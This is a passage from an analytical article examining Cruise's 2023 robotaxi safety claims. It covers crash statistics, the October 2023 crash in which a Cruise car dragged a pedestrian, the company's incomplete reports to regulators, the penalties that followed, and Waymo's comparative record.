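Vogt's July answer also had implications for drivers' jobs. He noted that San Francisco had more than 10,000 human ride-hail drivers, who did not work 20 hours a day "like a robotaxi could". By that reasoning, 3,000 robotaxis working 20 hours a day would supply as many hours as 10,000 drivers working six hours each.

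Wolf Street's *Full Commercialization of Robotaxis Arrives in San Francisco* (2023) connected the remark to union and activist fears that drivers would lose their work. Taxi and ride-hail drivers raised the same concern at the hearing. The Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, shared the objection, although its regional vice-president Peter Finn focused on public safety in his statement after the vote.

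At Disrupt, Vogt focused on the benefits to passengers. He called ride-hailing "a luxury good" in which the customer pays for a share of a human chauffeur's time, and he expected robotaxi prices to "drop substantially" within a couple of years. Lower fares would benefit passengers, but much of the saving would come from not paying a driver, so this argument did not address the unions' objections.

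Korosec also asked whether Cruise was committed to staying in San Francisco if the state revoked its latest permit. Vogt declined to promise that it would stay, but did not threaten to leave. "Well, if it gets to that point, we can have that discussion," he said, before turning to the letters of support. Mission Local reported this as Vogt saying that Cruise might leave altogether, and SFist wrote that he had acknowledged the possibility.

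Vogt applied some pressure elsewhere in the interview. He complained that California had "a longer process" than states such as Texas, and said that cities "ready and willing to have this technology will get it first". That might worry officials who wanted robotaxis in San Francisco, but several readers who commented under Mission Local's article urged Cruise to leave.

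## Did the evidence bear out Vogt's claims?

Vogt mainly claimed that Cruise's cars were already safer than human drivers. The 2023 evidence suggested that they crashed less often than San Francisco's ride-hail drivers. But Cruise had not driven enough miles to show that its cars injured fewer people, and it would have needed far more to draw any conclusion about deaths.

On 2 October, 12 days after Vogt said that Cruise already reported its safety data, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. The company left the dragging out of its first reports to federal regulators. It lost its California permits that month, and Vogt resigned in November. Waymo's record has since made his broader claim about driverless cars look much stronger, but it doesn't support his claims about Cruise's cars.

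### Four crashes in 790,000 miles

The city counted four injury collisions in about 790,000 miles, or roughly five per million miles. The CPUC had objected that this was too little driving to judge by.

Four crashes are too few to estimate a crash rate precisely. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, their number over a given distance follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how much a count varies by chance. For four observed crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 1.1 to 10.2. Over 790,000 miles, that is a rate of about 1.4 to 13 crashes per million miles.

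Waymo (2023) used a benchmark of 2.78 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in the areas where it operated, which is well inside that range. The city's data were therefore compatible with Cruise's cars being anywhere from half as dangerous as those drivers to more than four times as dangerous.

Leaving out the three cars with safety drivers leaves only one crash, the left turn in June 2022, which is too few to support Vogt's claim. In a blog post about its first million driverless miles, completed in February 2023, Cruise also reported a single injury collision, apparently the same one. One crash in a million miles gives an interval of about 0.03 to 5.6 crashes per million miles, which again includes the human benchmark. Police held the other driver responsible, but Cruise recalled the software and made its cars drive more defensively in that situation.

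The CPUC wrote that no reported incident had caused "bodily harm to passengers or the public", but its appendix listed the June 2022 crash, after which people in both vehicles were treated for minor injuries. The CPUC also wrote in the resolution that none of the five collisions under Cruise's paid driverless permit had caused injuries. That may be because Cruise held several permits and the crash fell under a different one, but the CPUC did not limit its broader statement to any permit. The commissioners may have meant only the stalls and emergency interference that the city had reported, but they offered the broader statement as evidence of a "good safety record".

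### Cruise's comparison with ride-hail drivers

Cruise had better evidence than the single injury count. It worked with General Motors, the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech on a study of human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, and published the results on 27 September 2023. The researchers recorded 5.6 million miles of ordinary driving between 2016 and 2018, excluding some high-speed roads. Instruments in the cars let them count minor crashes that drivers would never have reported, and they used a statistical model to estimate how many crashes the instruments had missed.

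Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* gives the crash rates for human ridehail drivers, and *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* (2023) gives the reductions the company claimed for its first million driverless miles. Together they can be used to estimate how many Cruise collisions each claim was based on.

| Type of collision | Human rate per million miles | Cruise's claimed reduction | Implied number of Cruise collisions |
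|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.9 | 65% | About 23 |
| Driver or car mainly responsible | 32.45 | 94% | About 2 |
| Meaningful risk of injury | 11.76 | 74% | About 3 |

Cruise had recorded 36 collisions over that distance. It apparently left out about 13 because its sensors can detect contact too light to have been counted in the study of human drivers. This adjustment is reasonable, but outsiders had to trust Cruise to make it fairly.

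The 94% figure for responsibility is the least convincing. Cruise investigated each of its own collisions and decided whether its car had contributed more than the other party, but it assumed that human drivers were mainly responsible for half of their crashes.

Cruise's injury figure rests on only three collisions, but human drivers would have had about 12 over the same distance, and luck alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap. However, Cruise counted crashes severe enough to risk an injury, not actual injuries.

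Safe Autonomy (2023), a blog about self-driving safety, welcomed the study but raised several other problems:

- The human drivers were mostly young men in leased cars, and almost a third were under 30, so they did not represent ordinary motorists.
- The comparison did not appear to control for weather, congestion or time of day.
- Cruise had driven about 5 million miles by then, while San Francisco has roughly one road death per 100 million miles.

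The time of day could matter a lot, because Cruise's paid driverless rides were still limited to the night and its cars may have met less traffic than the human drivers did. Whether the cars looked safe depended heavily on which human drivers they were compared with. Safe Autonomy also cited a separate analysis of crash reports which found that Cruise and Waymo crashed four to eight times as often as average American drivers, but about as often as California's ride-hail drivers.

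Vogt therefore had evidence for a narrower claim, that Cruise's cars had fewer collisions than Uber and Lyft drivers in the same city. Cruise acknowledged in its earlier post that its record was still in the "early stages of gaining the statistical power" it needed. None of these figures covered unplanned stops.

### The crash of 2 October

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing at Fifth and Market streets against the signal. The driver fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, where a Cruise robotaxi braked hard but ran over her. The robotaxi stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off with her underneath. It reached about 7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet before stopping again. She was seriously hurt.

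Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why. According to Cruise's summary, Exponent concluded that the car had correctly tracked both the woman and the Nissan before the crash. The software then mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying put. A mapping error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. Pulling over made this crash worse, though it makes sense after a minor bump, when a stopped car would block the street.

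The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and his chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify grounding the cars, given their overall record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case" (an extremely rare event). This account comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC.

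Vogt was probably right that it was rare. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. But Vogt had told investors that a city could absorb several thousand robotaxis. A small fleet might never have another such collision, but at the estimated rate, 3,000 cars each driving 100 miles a day could expect one about every 1 to 11 months.

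Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems in November and said that a car with the update would have stayed still. By then the cars had operated with the fault for more than three weeks.

The crash shows that cars with a low collision rate can still make a mistake that an attentive human would be unlikely to make. The Cruise car ran over a woman and then drove on because its system did not register that she was there. The crash does not show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers on average, because a human driver caused the first collision and one serious injury in about 5 million miles is too few to give a reliable rate.

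### What Cruise told regulators and reporters

Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Matt Wood, an engineering director, had worked it out by 3:45 a.m. Senior leaders, including Vogt, discussed it at a meeting three hours later.

Cruise staff then met the mayor's office, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the DMV. They planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging and let it "speak for itself". Wood played it from his home computer, but his internet connection kept failing, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. That afternoon the video played properly for San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments, whose officials asked about the dragging.

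The DMV's account is worse for Cruise. Its officials said that the video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and that they learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video the DMV had seen, but thought the agency's complaint was "not without justification".

The case against Cruise is clearer on its dealings with the press. Its communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop "immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", hours after senior leaders knew this was false. They also kept showing journalists a video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian.

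Vogt had helped draft the first public statement before he knew about the dragging, and colleagues remembered him saying that nothing would go to the media without his approval. After he learned of the dragging, he took part in discussions about whether to correct the statement. The leadership team left it unchanged. One participant said they thought Cruise would lose credibility by editing it, and the communications chief wanted to avoid another round of news stories.

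Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders or employees had set out to mislead them. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day, which is evidence against an intent to hide it. But the firm had not interviewed the regulators, and Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors.

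On 24 October, 75 days after the CPUC vote, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) gave two separate grounds: the cars were not safe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. On the DMV's reading of the evidence, Cruise would have lost its permits on the first ground even if it had described the crash perfectly. Most of the later penalties were for what it failed to disclose.

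| Date | Authority | What Cruise did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | CPUC | Withheld information for 15 days | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | Filed incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | Filed a false record | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

The CPUC penalty was the legal maximum of $7,500 a day, Claims Journal (2024) reported. Cruise had first offered $75,000. *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024) covers the NHTSA penalty.

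The federal case is the most serious. NHTSA required a written description of what happened before, during and after a crash, but Cruise left the dragging out of the reports it filed one day and ten days afterwards. Quinn Emanuel attributed the omission partly to Cruise leaving a paralegal in charge of the filings. But according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company accepted responsibility for providing a false record with "intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation. Prosecutors charged the company, not Vogt, and under a deferred prosecution agreement they could take the charge to court if Cruise broke its terms.

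This badly undermines Vogt's September answer to Nancy Pelosi that Cruise already reported the safety data she wanted. Within two weeks of that answer, the company filed a report that omitted the most important fact about the worst crash in its history. The omission also gives outsiders reason to be warier of Cruise's earlier comparison with human drivers, which relied on the company's own classification of its collisions, although there is no sign that Cruise falsified those figures.

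### Vogt's last weeks at Cruise

Vogt was more forthcoming in early November, after a news story described how much Cruise's cars depended on remote staff. He replied on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, that the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time in complex cities. He thought the rate was already so low that reducing it much further would save little money. Cruise added that a remote session typically occurred every four to five miles, Gizmodo reported.

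Remote staff only advised the cars, so these numbers don't mean that people were secretly driving them. But the numbers help explain the stalls. In a fleet of 3,000 cars, 60 to 120 would need help at any moment on an ordinary day. If many cars met the same obstacle at once, or the phone network slowed down, they could need help faster than the staff could give it.

On 18 November, the day before he resigned, Vogt apologised to employees in an email quoted by BusinessLIVE (2023). "As CEO, I take responsibility for the situation Cruise is in today," he wrote, adding that there were "no excuses". He said the company needed to do more on safety, transparency and community engagement. Two months earlier he had dismissed much of the criticism on those subjects as sensationalism.

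General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. Vogt responded on X by calling GM "a bunch of dummies". He evidently still thought the business was worth pursuing, but he did not revisit his 2023 safety claims in the post. The benefits he had promised depended on a large fleet, which Cruise never ran, so nobody can now check whether it would have delivered them.

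### Waymo's record and California's newer rules

Waymo, Cruise's rival, provided better evidence for driverless cars in general. By the end of October 2023 its cars had driven 7.1 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo estimated that there would have been 17 more injuries if people had driven the same distance. In San Francisco, its cars also had a lower crash rate than local drivers.

At the human crash rate Waymo used, drivers would have had about 20 injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. Waymo's cars had 3, a difference very unlikely to be due to luck. Waymo made the comparison itself, and the distance was too short to compare death rates. But the result supported Vogt's broader point that driverless cars could be much safer than human drivers.

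Waymo's driving record doesn't show that Vogt was right about Cruise. Waymo's cars use different software and sensors, and a different company decides when they are ready and how to respond when they fail. A Cruise car dragged a woman because of a fault in its collision software, and Waymo's record can't be used to estimate how often that fault, or others like it, would have hurt someone.

Waymo's cars can also obstruct traffic, even though they are very good at avoiding injuries. When a large power cut hit San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at intersections where the traffic lights had gone out, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said that its cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation, and that so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. City officials had raised almost exactly this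 possibility after Cruise's cars stalled in North Beach in 2023.

California legislators have since addressed some of the city's other complaints. Assembly Bill 1777, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, took effect in July 2026. When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, police can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, since there is no driver to sign a ticket. Companies must also give emergency crews a way to speak to a remote human from beside the car. When emergency officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, the company has two minutes to direct the cars to leave or avoid it.

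These rules should help firefighters who would otherwise have to bang on a robotaxi's window, but they don't stop a car from misreading a scene. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept its cars running on city streets.
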